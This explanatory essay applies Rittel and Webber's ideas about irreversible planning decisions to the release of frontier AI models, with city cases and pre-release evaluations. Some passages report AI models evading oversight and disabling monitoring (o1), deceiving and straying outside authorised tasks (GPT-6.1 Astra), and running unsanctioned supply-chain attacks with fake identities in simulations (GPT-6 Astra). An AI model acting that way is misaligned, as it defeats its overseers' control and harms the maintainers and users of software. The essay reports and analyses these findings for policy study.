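# Rittel and Webber's "one-shot operation" and "no right to be wrong", applied to releasing frontier AI models

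## What did Rittel and Webber mean by a one-shot operation and no right to be wrong?

A wicked problem is a social or policy problem that has no definitive statement and no final test of whether a solution succeeded. The standard account comes from Horst Rittel, a professor of design, and Melvin Webber, a professor of city planning, both at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) described ten properties of such problems, two of which concern mistakes. One is that every solution is a "one-shot operation", meaning that planners cannot undo an attempt and try again, so every attempt counts. The other is that the planner "has no right to be wrong".

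Rittel and Webber had freeways and schools in mind. Half a century later, their two claims also bear on whether AI companies should release each new, more capable model. If a release is a one-shot operation, the company has to get it right before the public has used the model. If the company also has no right to be wrong, it has to answer for whatever follows. Rittel and Webber's actual argument is narrower than these phrases suggest.

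Rittel and Webber first presented the argument in Boston in December 1969, to a panel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, to explain a public revolt against the professions. Residents were fighting highway routes and urban renewal schemes in the courts and the streets, and people were also angry at schools, police forces and welfare agencies. The timing seemed odd, because the professions had paved the streets, piped clean water into nearly every building and all but ended the dread diseases. Rittel and Webber thought those had been the easy problems, because almost everyone agreed on what was wrong and what would count as fixing it. Society could therefore hand the job to technically skilled people and ask only that they do it efficiently. The professions then applied the same habits, "the cognitive style of science and the occupational style of engineering", to problems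 on which no such agreement existed.

Rittel described the textbook method of systems analysis, which he was attacking, in *On the Planning Crisis*, a 1971 lecture in Karlsruhe that he published in 1972. The analyst understands the problem, gathers information, analyses it, generates solutions, picks the best one and carries it out. Then the analyst tests the result, modifies it if necessary and learns for the next time. To call a solution a one-shot operation is to say that the analyst can't take those last steps.

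Rittel and Webber called the problems for which the method works "tame". Their examples are an equation, the structure of an unknown chemical compound, and a chess position in which White must mate in five moves. In each, it is clear what the task is and when it is finished. Where to put a freeway, how to adjust a tax rate, what to teach in schools and what to do about crime are "wicked" problems, and so, they thought, are nearly all questions of public policy. They meant "wicked" in the sense of a malignant growth or a vicious circle, not in the sense of evil. Society can only settle such a problem for a while before it has to settle it again.

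Rittel applied the category to companies as well as governments. One of his examples of a wicked problem, in a talk in Karlsruhe to people concerned with business productivity, was whether a company should introduce a new product. Deciding whether to release a new AI model is therefore close to the cases he started with.

### Why every attempt counts

The argument about one-shot operations depends on the fourth property of wicked problems, that a solution has no immediate and no ultimate test. The few people who care about a chess problem can check an answer on the spot. A plan that has been carried out, however, sends waves of consequences through other people's lives over a period with no clear end, and nobody can trace them all in advance. A late repercussion may outweigh everything the plan had achieved until then, in which case, Rittel and Webber observed, it would have been better never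 to have carried it out. First-year results, good or bad, therefore prove less than they seem to.

That point is about when anyone can tell whether a plan has worked, while the fifth property is about whether its effects can be repaired. In science, mathematics, chess and mechanical design, people can make trial runs without penalty. A lost game of chess, for example, seldom matters to other games or to anyone who does not play. But every solution to a planning problem leaves traces that nobody can remove. A city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it, because by then the road has changed many people's lives and used up a great deal of money. The effects of an experimental school curriculum stay with its pupils into adulthood. Rittel told his audience in Karlsruhe that nobody can set up a factory, see how it runs, demolish it and build it again until it works.

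The freeway and the curriculum are hard to undo for different reasons. Building a freeway is itself hard to reverse, because the structure stays in place. The city could demolish it, at great cost, which is presumably why Rittel and Webber wrote only that nobody can correct it "easily". A school board can drop a curriculum at the end of the year, and next year's pupils will never be taught it, but the board cannot undo the effects on pupils who have already been through it.

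Rittel and Webber's heading for this property says that every solution to a wicked problem is a one-shot operation. Rittel was blunter still in the lecture, where he said that wicked problems allow no trial and error or experimentation at all. But the paragraph under the heading ends with a condition that readers can easily miss. It says that every trial counts whenever actions are "effectively irreversible" and whenever the consequences have long half-lives. This conditional version is easier to defend and more useful, because in any particular case we can check whether anyone can take the action back and how long its effects will last.

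Both are matters of degree, and Rittel and Webber set no threshold. They even counted spending money as an irreversible act. By that standard even a trivial purchase is irreversible, so irreversibility alone cannot make a trial count. Its effects also have to last, and to matter to somebody while they do.

Rittel and Webber add that every attempt to reverse a decision, or to correct its bad effects, poses another set of wicked problems with the same dilemmas. Tearing down the freeway is itself a planning decision, with its own costs and displaced traffic, and no final test will show whether it was right. It also takes place in a city that has already adapted to the road, so a mistake can still matter even if "we can always undo it." It does not follow that reversal is impossible, or that it does as much damage as the original mistake. A small correction can pose a small problem, although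 Rittel and Webber had doubts about small steps as well.

### Why the planner has no right to be wrong

The tenth property draws on Karl Popper's argument in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that scientists cannot prove a hypothesis. They can only try to refute it, and the more attempts it withstands, the better its "corroboration". Rittel and Webber noted that scientists therefore do not blame a colleague for proposing a hypothesis that later fails, so long as the colleague followed the rules of the game. Planners have no such immunity. They aim to improve some part of the world in which people live, and they "are liable for the consequences of the actions they generate", which can matter a great deal to the people affected.

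Rittel made the same point more simply in the lecture. Nobody blames a chess player for losing, or a scientist for stating a wrong hypothesis for others to refute. But Rittel said that a person who takes on a wicked problem is responsible for what they do.

Rittel and Webber argued separately for the fifth property, that every solution is a one-shot operation, and the tenth, that planners have no right to be wrong. They did not conclude from planners' inability to learn by trial and error that planners are fully liable for every error. They based the fifth property on irreversible actions and lasting consequences, and the tenth on what planners are trying to do and the people they affect. Their discussion of the tenth does not mention whether those effects are reversible. It also does not refer back to the fifth, although they cross-reference properties elsewhere, citing the first under the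 second, and the fifth and seventh under the ninth.

Rittel and Webber wrote "liable", and Rittel said "responsible" in the lecture; "fully" is not their word either. Neither word makes clear how far a planner is answerable, or whether one who took every reasonable care is as answerable as one who took none. The scientist's immunity depended on keeping to the rules. The passage leaves open whether planning has such rules, and whether keeping to them would be a defence.

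In ordinary cases, either claim can hold without the other. A council that closes a shopping street for a month and then reopens it has reversed its decision, but it still owes the shopkeepers an explanation for their lost trade, and perhaps money. A scientist who uses up the only sample of a rare meteorite on a hypothesis that fails can't repeat the experiment, but colleagues who thought it worth doing won't hold the result against her. Irreversibility does have some bearing on blame. When nobody can put a mistake right, the people it harmed can hope only for compensation or an apology, so it matters more to them that someone should answer for it. This makes the question of liability more important, but it doesn't determine how much liability there is.

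Rittel and Webber insisted that solutions to wicked problems are good or bad, never true or false, and that people will judge them differently according to their interests and values. A plan is therefore "wrong" when it turns out badly for people, in the judgment of those entitled to judge it. This differs from the factual error a chemist makes by naming the wrong compound. The judges may well disagree, and their verdict never quite becomes final because the plan's consequences have no clear end. Rittel advised planners facing this standard to look for others willing to share the risk, rather than to give up planning.

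### What it means to release a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of work, from answering questions to writing software. It contains a neural network, a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training starts with weights that produce nonsense and adjusts them little by little, using vast amounts of data, until the outputs become useful. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, a survey of the field, put the number of weights in a large network at billions or trillions. They also point out that training is very expensive, while each query to the finished model costs very little once someone has paid for the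 machines to run it on.

The money spent on training pays for the weights. Anyone with a copy of them and powerful enough computers can run the model without repeating the training. They can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to alter how it behaves. Developers routinely do this themselves. Leech and colleagues describe the usual method as a long first phase of training on unlabelled data, followed by fine-tuning on examples of what the developer wants. A developer may fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone else who has the weights can use the same technique to teach it something different.

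A company can let the public use a model in two ways. In a hosted release, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet and get back only the outputs. The developer can refuse customers, filter inputs and outputs, replace the model or switch it off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone may download, run, fine-tune and share them.

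An open-weight release meets Rittel and Webber's condition that an action be effectively irreversible. It resembles the freeway but is even harder to undo. A city can close a freeway it regrets, but once strangers have downloaded a model's weights, the developer does not know how many copies exist or who has them, and has no way to recall them. It is less clear that the release meets their other condition, that the consequences last a long time. Copies of a file do not wear out, but a model that alarms people this year may interest nobody once better ones are free to download. How long the consequences last depends on what people do with the model in the meantime and whether the harm they do with it is lasting.

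A hosted release is more like the curriculum. The company can end access at any time, but it cannot take back what users have already obtained from the model. If the model gave someone a bad recipe, it did little harm and the company can correct the fault. If it helped someone break into a hospital's computers, ending access will not undo the harm to patients. A hosted release may therefore be a one-shot operation, and the developer often will not know whether it was until afterwards. The rider applies here as well, since withdrawing a model disrupts the work of people who have come to rely on it.

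The claim therefore has to distinguish between kinds of release. A developer can almost fully reverse a release while it hosts the model, but once it publishes the same weights, it can't recall them. A single rule for both cases would be either too lenient about publishing weights or too strict about hosting.

### Two earlier applications to AI

Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, applied all ten properties to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches or surpasses human abilities across many domains. Doker treated AGI as a hypothesis that regulators should prepare for, and found one-shot operations both in lawmaking and in the decisions an AGI would make. The European Union's AI Act does not mention AGI, and Doker counted the omission as a one-off decision with lasting effects because other countries copy European rules, as the drafters of a Turkish bill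 did in 2024. An AGI's own decisions, in fields such as health care or finance, could set off irreversible chains of events.

Neither of these is a company's decision to release a model, and the AI Act shows how loosely the idea can be applied. Legislators can amend the Act but can't get back the time during which others copied the old version, so it is irreversible at most in the way the curriculum is.

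The only release that Doker describes in any detail is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from the messages people sent it. Users fed it racist material to test its limits, it began to post offensive messages of its own, and Microsoft shut it down. Doker grants that the damage was contained, but asks what would have happened if Tay had been an AGI that resisted shutdown. Doker cites tests of OpenAI's o1 model from December 2024 as signs of such resistance. When instructed to achieve a goal at all costs, o1 tried to evade its developers' oversight, and it tried to disable the monitoring in 5 per cent of the cases where its goals conflicted with theirs. These results are a serious reason not to assume that developers will always be able to shut a model down. But they are evidence of attempts in a test, and Microsoft was able to withdraw Tay, which it hosted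 itself, within days at most and with some embarrassment.

Doker's remedy fits poorly with the diagnosis. Doker argues that regulators will get no second chance if they neglect the problem, yet wants them to adopt rules that they keep reassessing and recalibrating, and to use regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new technology under supervision. This is learning by trial and error. It makes sense if only some regulatory mistakes are reversible, a possibility that the two conditions allow but the slogan alone rules out.

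Doker argues that regulators have no right to be wrong because their errors could have severe and irreversible consequences, whereas scientists can correct theirs. Rittel and Webber did not make this inference. They contrasted planners, who are blamed for their errors, with scientists, who are not. On Doker's reading, an AI developer that could reverse a release would recover some right to be wrong about it, but on the original reading it would still have to answer to the people the release had harmed in the meantime.

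Leech and colleagues take the opposite approach in their survey of ten problems that AI researchers must get right by 2050, a list taken from the AI2050 programme. In a section written by Simson Garfinkel, they argue that such problems are not wicked once they are stated precisely enough, and they propose separating facts from values. If a problem is mainly about facts, and people agree on a "loss function", meaning a formula that places every outcome on one scale from better to worse, it should have a near-optimal solution. Overcoming the technical limits of current AI is such a problem, because researchers have accepted criteria for success and can test whether they have met them.

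The disagreement with Doker is smaller over the release of models. Leech and colleagues concede that problems which directly involve human values are "better candidates" for wickedness, and they include socially responsible deployment among these. They say nobody can test a purported solution to such a problem on technical grounds alone, because people judge it by how well it fits their values. A release decision raises both technical questions and questions of values. Testers can try to find out whether a model can walk a novice through making a poison, but not whether the model's usefulness to a million other people justifies the risk. An agreed loss function would make the whole decision technical, but there isn't one. Rittel and Webber had already addressed this approach in their remarks on mathematical optimisation, where they wrote that constructing the measure of performance is itself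 the wicked part of the problem.

The survey gives city plumbing as an example of a problem that is not wicked. Engineers know how to bring fresh water into buildings and carry the waste away, and they can design a system that comes near the best possible. But a city that lays its water mains in the wrong place has already spent the money and dug up the streets, and it can hardly start again more easily than a city that regrets a freeway. So a tame problem can also have a one-shot solution. Someone who accepts everything Leech and colleagues say about testability, and treats the release of a model as engineering, would still need to know what the developer can take back and how long the effects it can't take back will last. Neither Leech and colleagues nor Doker asks this about a release when deciding what is wicked.

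## Is it true that planners cannot learn by trial and error?

Rittel and Webber took their account of how scientists treat mistakes from Karl Popper, but Popper did not share their view of planning. He thought governments could learn from their mistakes much as scientists do, provided they kept each experiment small. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he defended "piecemeal social engineering", which means reforming one institution at a time instead of rebuilding a whole society to a plan. He argued that hardly anyone can judge whether such a plan would work or how much suffering it would involve. He considered a blueprint for health insurance or an arbitration court much simpler, and wrote that if it goes wrong, "the damage is not very great" and it is not very difficult to fix.

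In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper described a reformer who makes a small adjustment, compares the results with what they expected, and adjusts again. Popper also warned against reforms so sweeping that nobody could tell which change had caused which effect. Education was one of his examples of a manageable reform, whereas Rittel and Webber used a school curriculum to show that mistakes leave permanent traces. To that extent, their disagreement is factual and concerns how much harm a failed school reform does and how long the harm lasts.

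Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, turned the preference for small steps into a theory of administration in *The science of "muddling" through* (Lindblom, 1959). He imagined an official making policy on inflation. The textbook method would have the official rank every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and then compare every possible policy, from the abolition of all markets to the removal of all public controls. Nobody can do this, so a real official picks a simple goal, such as keeping prices level, considers a few policies that differ little from the present one, and expects to return to the problem before long. Lindblom thought this was sensible as well as common. An official who moves in small steps knows from earlier steps roughly what the next will do, can check one prediction before relying on another, and can often correct a mistake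 fairly quickly.

Lindblom attacked this textbook method because nobody can foresee all the consequences of a policy, and Rittel later attacked it in Karlsruhe for much the same reason. Lindblom concluded that officials should take a small step and see what happens. Rittel and Webber thought that by the time officials saw the results, the step would already have changed people's lives. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, found that Lindblom's full strategy had almost disappeared, although its main rules of thumb were thriving in many applied fields, often alongside the kind of optimisation that Lindblom distrusted.

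Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, applied similar reasoning to new technology in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", the demand that nobody introduce a technology before solving the problems it will create. Wildavsky argued that people discover many dangers only by trying things, and that accepting small dangers helps them avoid big ones. If any conceivable harm is enough to forbid a trial, nothing changes and people stay exposed to existing dangers. He therefore thought resilience, the ability to learn from an error and recover in better shape, was usually a better strategy than prevention.

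Wildavsky did say "usually", and he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written that people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe. Popper's case for small reforms also assumed limited damage and easy readjustment, and Lindblom's assumed that officials could correct mistakes quickly. Rittel and Webber had nearly the opposite conditions in mind when they wrote that every trial counts. So these writers mainly disagree about how many policies meet each set of conditions.

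### When small steps make things worse

Rittel and Webber also replied to incrementalism, the usual name for Lindblom's approach. Their reply comes under their eighth property, that every wicked problem can be considered a symptom of another problem. Street crime, for example, may be a symptom of poverty, poor opportunities or moral decay. Planners have no logical rule for deciding how far up this chain to go. The larger the problem, the harder it is to do anything about it, but if they choose a smaller one, they may only be treating a symptom.

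A small step can therefore succeed and still make the larger problem harder to deal with. Rittel and Webber wrote that "marginal improvement does not guarantee overall improvement", and gave the example of an organisation that computerises its paperwork. Its costs fall and the work gets easier, but the new system also reinforces the way the organisation already runs. Restructuring then costs more, and the people who control the information gain the power to resist it.

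This objection applies even if every step is reversible. The organisation could go back to paper next month, but it has no reason to, because the computers do what it bought them to do. Popper's procedure would not reveal the problem, because the results match the expectations. But Rittel and Webber showed only that small steps can entrench a larger problem. Large steps can too, and a freeway limits how a city can change more than a computer limits how an office can. Their argument is a good reason to ask where a series of small steps is leading, but it gives planners little reason to take one big step instead.

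### The critics of the concept

Other writers think the whole category of wicked problems is a mistake. In *The wicked, wicked problems*, the philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos argue that Rittel and Webber compared planning with a caricature of science, because natural scientists also face problems that are hard to define and solutions that are hard to test. Arrhenius and Roussos call the list of ten properties a hodgepodge, so vague that either all of society's problems or almost none of them count as wicked, depending on how the list is read.

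Planners can learn from field experiments, for which Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee shared the 2019 prize in economics. In a typical field experiment, researchers introduce a policy in some villages or schools, chosen at random, and compare them with others that carry on as before. A government can learn from a few thousand people before applying a policy to millions. Rittel and Webber could reply that those few thousand still have to live with the result. That is a reason to run such trials carefully, but a mistake that affects a hundred schools is much smaller than one that affects every school in the country.

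Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, reject the division into wicked and tame problems and instead rank problems by "problematicity", which depends on the political distance between the people arguing about them. A problem is highly problematic when the parties insist on staying so far apart that they can't agree even on partial answers. Practitioners make progress by breaking such a problem into smaller questions they can agree on. On this account, a problem can become more or less tractable over time, whereas Rittel and Webber treated wickedness as part of a problem's nature.

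The criticism matters in practice because a label can discourage people from trying. In *Wicked problems*, a review of 55 papers that use the term, Lönngren and van Poeck (2020) report complaints that it can lead to paralysis and that people use it to excuse failure. But even if Turnbull and Hoppe are right to drop the concept, the question of one-shot operations remains. Political distance doesn't determine whether anyone can undo an action. Flooding a valley for a dam is just as hard to undo when the city council voted for it unanimously.

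### Stockholm's congestion charge

Rittel and Webber listed adjusting tax rates as a wicked problem. Stockholm's congestion charge is a fair test because it is legally a tax and people fought over it bitterly. According to Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, the city's mayor had promised before the 2002 election that there would be no road tolls. The Social Democrats then needed the Green party's support to govern the country, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial in return.

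From January to July 2006, drivers paid one or two euros each time they crossed the boundary of the inner city on a weekday, up to six euros a day. The charge was meant to cut traffic across the boundary by 10 to 15 per cent. After a few weeks, traffic settled at about 22 per cent below its 2005 level. The authorities ended the charge in July, and the city voted in September on whether to bring it back.

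Before the trial, a poll found only 43 per cent of the city's voters in favour, according to the Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020). In the referendum after it, 53 per cent voted yes. A poll and a vote are not quite comparable, but newspaper coverage also became more favourable. Eliasson cites a study in which the share of negative articles fell from 39 to 22 per cent and the share of positive ones rose from 3 to 42 per cent. In Edinburgh, by contrast, residents voted before anyone had tried the charge, and a clear majority rejected it, according to *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment.

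Switching the charge off also produced evidence. Traffic rebounded almost at once, though it stayed 5 to 10 per cent below the 2005 level for the next year. Eliasson thinks some drivers had probably formed new habits, but warns that roadworks and faulty equipment make the figure uncertain. When the charge returned in August 2007, traffic fell to roughly its level during the trial. It's hard to attribute these changes to anything but the charge. Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, found that the charge's effect grew slightly over the first five years, once they had allowed for other influences on traffic.

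Stockholm's planners tried a contested congestion charge, measured its effects, removed it and then reintroduced it. Rittel's blunt statement that wicked problems allow no trial and error is therefore false. But the trial was risky. Eliasson reports that many supporters of congestion charges had opposed, or at least doubted the wisdom of, such a hurried trial because they feared that a failure would block the idea for years. If the trial had failed, the city could have switched off the charge in a day but might not have been able to persuade voters to try again.

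The charge also had a consequence of the kind that Rittel and Webber's eighth property describes. After the vote, national and regional politicians agreed on a ten-year infrastructure package worth around 10 billion euros and earmarked the revenue from the charge for a new bypass around Stockholm. In the 1990s, environmentalists had been interested in tolls as a way to manage traffic and had disliked plans to spend the money on motorways. The city could easily reverse the charge, but the charge was now helping to pay for a road that would be hard to undo. Whether that was a bad outcome depends on one's view of the bypass, but nobody could have learned of it from the trial's traffic counts.

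### San Francisco's Embarcadero Freeway

Rittel and Webber's own example, a freeway, is a harder case. In the late 1950s San Francisco got a double-deck freeway along its waterfront, meant to link the Bay Bridge with the Golden Gate Bridge. According to a University of Washington history, more than 30,000 people signed petitions against it, and construction stopped in 1958 after about a mile. The finished stretch stayed in use. Garrick and Billings, in *Case Studies of the Access and Mobility Impact of Freeway Removal*, put its peak traffic at about 60,000 cars a day, though other estimates are higher.

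In 1985 the city's Board of Supervisors voted to remove the freeway, at a cost of 171 million dollars. According to Reclaiming Old West Broad's *San Francisco Embarcadero*, voters rejected the plan the following year, after a campaign led largely by merchants who benefited from the traffic. An earthquake damaged the freeway in October 1989, and the authorities closed it. According to another University of Washington account, the closure amounted to a simulation of removal. Traffic was heavy at first, but the Congress for the New Urbanism's *Embarcadero Freeway removal* reports that the surrounding streets had enough spare capacity to absorb much of it, and that ridership on the regional railway rose by 15 per cent.

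The supervisors voted again for removal, six to five, and demolition began in February 1991. A six-lane boulevard replaced the freeway, and by 2000 it carried about 26,000 cars a day without the gridlock people had feared. The voters of 1986 had relied on a forecast that went untested until an earthquake closed the freeway. The city could have tested it much earlier by closing the ramps for a few months, a far smaller commitment than demolition.

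Rittel and Webber wrote that undoing a plan poses new problems of its own, and removing the freeway did not put everything back as it had been. Merchants in Chinatown had come to depend on the customers it brought during the about three decades it stood, and they wanted the city to rebuild it. The Los Angeles Times reported in *End of the Road Arrives for Embarcadero Freeway* that one of the freeway's former designers said at the demolition ceremony that he hoped city leaders would not "live to regret it".

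The cost of removing a freeway also varies enormously. Garrick and Billings report that Milwaukee spent $25 million to demolish one that would have cost about $100 million to repair. Boston spent about $15 billion, five times the estimate, to replace its elevated Central Artery with a tunnel, although that sum also paid for extra capacity. These examples come from cities that went through with removal, and several of the roads were short spurs or already falling apart. They are evidence that some freeways can be removed without much disruption, but not of how many.

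### Three tests

Stockholm could withdraw its congestion charge on a date set in advance, while San Francisco removed its freeway only after an earthquake damaged it. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, so asking three questions about a decision is more useful than asking whether it is a one-shot operation.

Learning by trial and error depends on whether the error shows in time, while somebody can still do something about it and before the harm has grown too large to bear. In Stockholm the effect on traffic was visible on the first day, and the evaluation produced almost 30 reports. The harm from a poor curriculum may become clear only when the pupils have left school.

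Stopping an action takes both the power to stop it and the willingness to use that power. Stockholm made stopping the default by giving its trial an end date, so that continuing required a new decision. San Francisco's supervisors had the votes to remove the freeway in 1985, but they couldn't win public support for removing it.

Some planning mistakes have effects that are easier to repair than others. A city can refund a toll that it should never have charged, and money or extra help can partly make up for many other harms, but no one can give a child back a wasted year of school.

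People can learn by trial and error if they can notice a mistake while there is still time to stop, and if the harm done by then is small enough to repair or accept. The worse the possible harm, the surer they need to be that both conditions hold. A shop trying new opening hours can simply guess that they do. If the first mistake could be the catastrophe that Wildavsky and Weiner had in mind, noticing it immediately would not help.

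The three tests apply to a series of steps as well as to each step in it. Stockholm's charge easily passes all three on its own, but the bypass that its revenue helped pay for does much worse on the second. A city that examined only the charge would have missed this.

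## How much can be learned before a model is released?

Stockholm had to charge real drivers for months to find out how they would respond. An AI developer is in a better position because it can run the finished model thousands of times, on whatever tasks it chooses, before the public uses it. Learning by trial and error requires mistakes to show up while someone can still stop. For a model, that depends on how much the developer can learn from these runs about what will happen once other people have it.

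### How an evaluation works

A pre-deployment evaluation usually begins with the model's abilities. Testers give the model tasks that would be dangerous if done for a malicious user, such as breaking into a computer, and count how often it succeeds. They often switch its safeguards off first, because they learn nothing about a model's skill from a refusal. For example, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests of a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. In one set of tests, the model had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on between 14 and 17 per cent at each of these levels. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "elite".

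Testers then look at how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests, published on the day of release, covers whether the model obeys restrictions, whether it leaves a trap alone during a difficult hacking exercise, and whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken. Two outside bodies, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute, contributed their own alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend.

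The safeguards need testing too. Testers try to talk the model out of its refusals, which is called jailbreaking, or hide instructions in material it will read. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol had, including over long tasks. That comparison with an older model doesn't show how often a determined attacker would succeed. If the developer plans to publish the weights, testers also have to consider what other people could modify the model to do.

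Finally, the developer compares the results with a threshold it wrote down beforehand and decides whether to release the model. OpenAI calls its top threshold for hacking "Critical". A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

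Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Four weeks later it released the model to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. Crossing the threshold therefore led OpenAI to delay the release and raise the standard for safeguards, but not to cancel the release. Once OpenAI had accepted that the model was dangerous without safeguards, the decision to release it depended mostly on how far the company trusted those safeguards.

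### The trial run that Rittel ruled out

Before releasing a model, a developer can more or less try it out and rebuild it until it works, which Rittel said nobody could do with a factory. Testers can restore exactly the same model after every run, so one run does not affect the next. They can also repeat a test with only one condition changed. Popper wanted small reforms to work this way, but a school board can never quite manage it because it cannot try two policies on identical pupils. If the results are bad, the developer can retrain the model or abandon it. The developer loses the money it spent, but the public has not had to live with the consequences.

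OpenAI abandoned a release in this way. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, whose story Reuters was relaying, reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. These are serious faults in a model that acts on people's behalf, and OpenAI found them while it could still withhold the model. It was also a good time to stop because no customers had come to depend on the model the way Chinatown's merchants had come to depend on the Embarcadero Freeway.

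So Rittel's blunt claim about trial and error fails here as it did in Stockholm, at least for some mistakes. But we can't infer from one shelved model how many faults such tests miss. If the developer's next model passes, the developer may have removed the fault or trained the model on similar tasks until it passed, and the new score alone won't distinguish the two. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

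OpenAI both set the standards that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and judged the results. A company less willing to lose a product might have interpreted them more generously, which is a good reason to let outsiders see the evidence. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

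In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners slightly overstates METR's power. An examiner works for a regulator with legal power over the bank, whereas METR's influence comes from what it can find out and publish. Delay in publishing may also matter more than redaction. If assessors find a serious fault but their report appears a month after release, the developer will have known before release, but nobody else will have been able to press it to wait.

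### The UK institute's hardest test

The AI Security Institute tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that involves a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts. The institute had left a route into the network for models to find.

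Zero Energy, the next range to make news, had no such route. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months on it, worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and had the National Cyber Security Centre review the design. The institute then tested three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards off, and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

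| Model | Release | Test on Zero Energy | Completed runs solved | Median time and cost of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | After release, judging by when the range was built | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Probably after release | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 10 to 13 November, before release | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

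The date for GPT-6 Astra is inferred from when the institute built its harder ranges. It built them after reporting on Mythos Preview in April, and a range that took five months to build could hardly have been ready before September. The date for GPT-6.2 Astra is firm, because Constantin reports that the institute tested a pre-release version over those four days, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the release date.

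Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute mistakenly started the models with more access to internal systems than intended, though without any login details, like an intruder who already had a foothold. The range had automated defences but no security team watching it, and it was smaller than most company networks. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether the models could avoid detection or do lasting damage on a live network. The institute nevertheless called its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Both Astra models went beyond known techniques, forming and testing hypotheses about the network and building their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before.

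GPT-6.2 Astra did show its dangerous ability before release, but only four days before. The public learned of the Zero Energy result two weeks after release, though OpenAI had already rated the model Critical in the system card it published at launch. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. The institute had turned the safeguards off, so its result can't show whether they work, which is what OpenAI most needed to know.

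Customers had probably been using GPT-6 Astra for some time, with its safeguards in place, before anyone tried it on this range. The delay made little difference, because OpenAI had already rated that model Critical as well. But anyone who had taken Irregular's "elite" category as the model's limit would have underestimated it. The results do not conflict, because Irregular's challenges and the institute's network are different tests, and a model's failure on one hard task is poor evidence about how it will do on another.

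Some evidence about the model's behaviour also arrived only after release. On 28 September, nearly four weeks later, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people's programs rely on. The model did this in 29.2 per cent of the simulations, inventing fake identities to get its code accepted (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). No real systems were involved. OpenAI had known of such behaviour at release, and Gooding had drawn attention to it in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The Institute's report added an outside measurement of how common it was in one kind of setting.

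### Why a clean result proves less than a bad one

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is ample evidence that it can break into a network like Zero Energy. Twelve failures would have been weaker evidence that it can't. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but the institute noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts. Rittel and Webber took this asymmetry from Popper. Testers can refute the hypothesis that a model is safe with a single bad example, but finding none only corroborates it.

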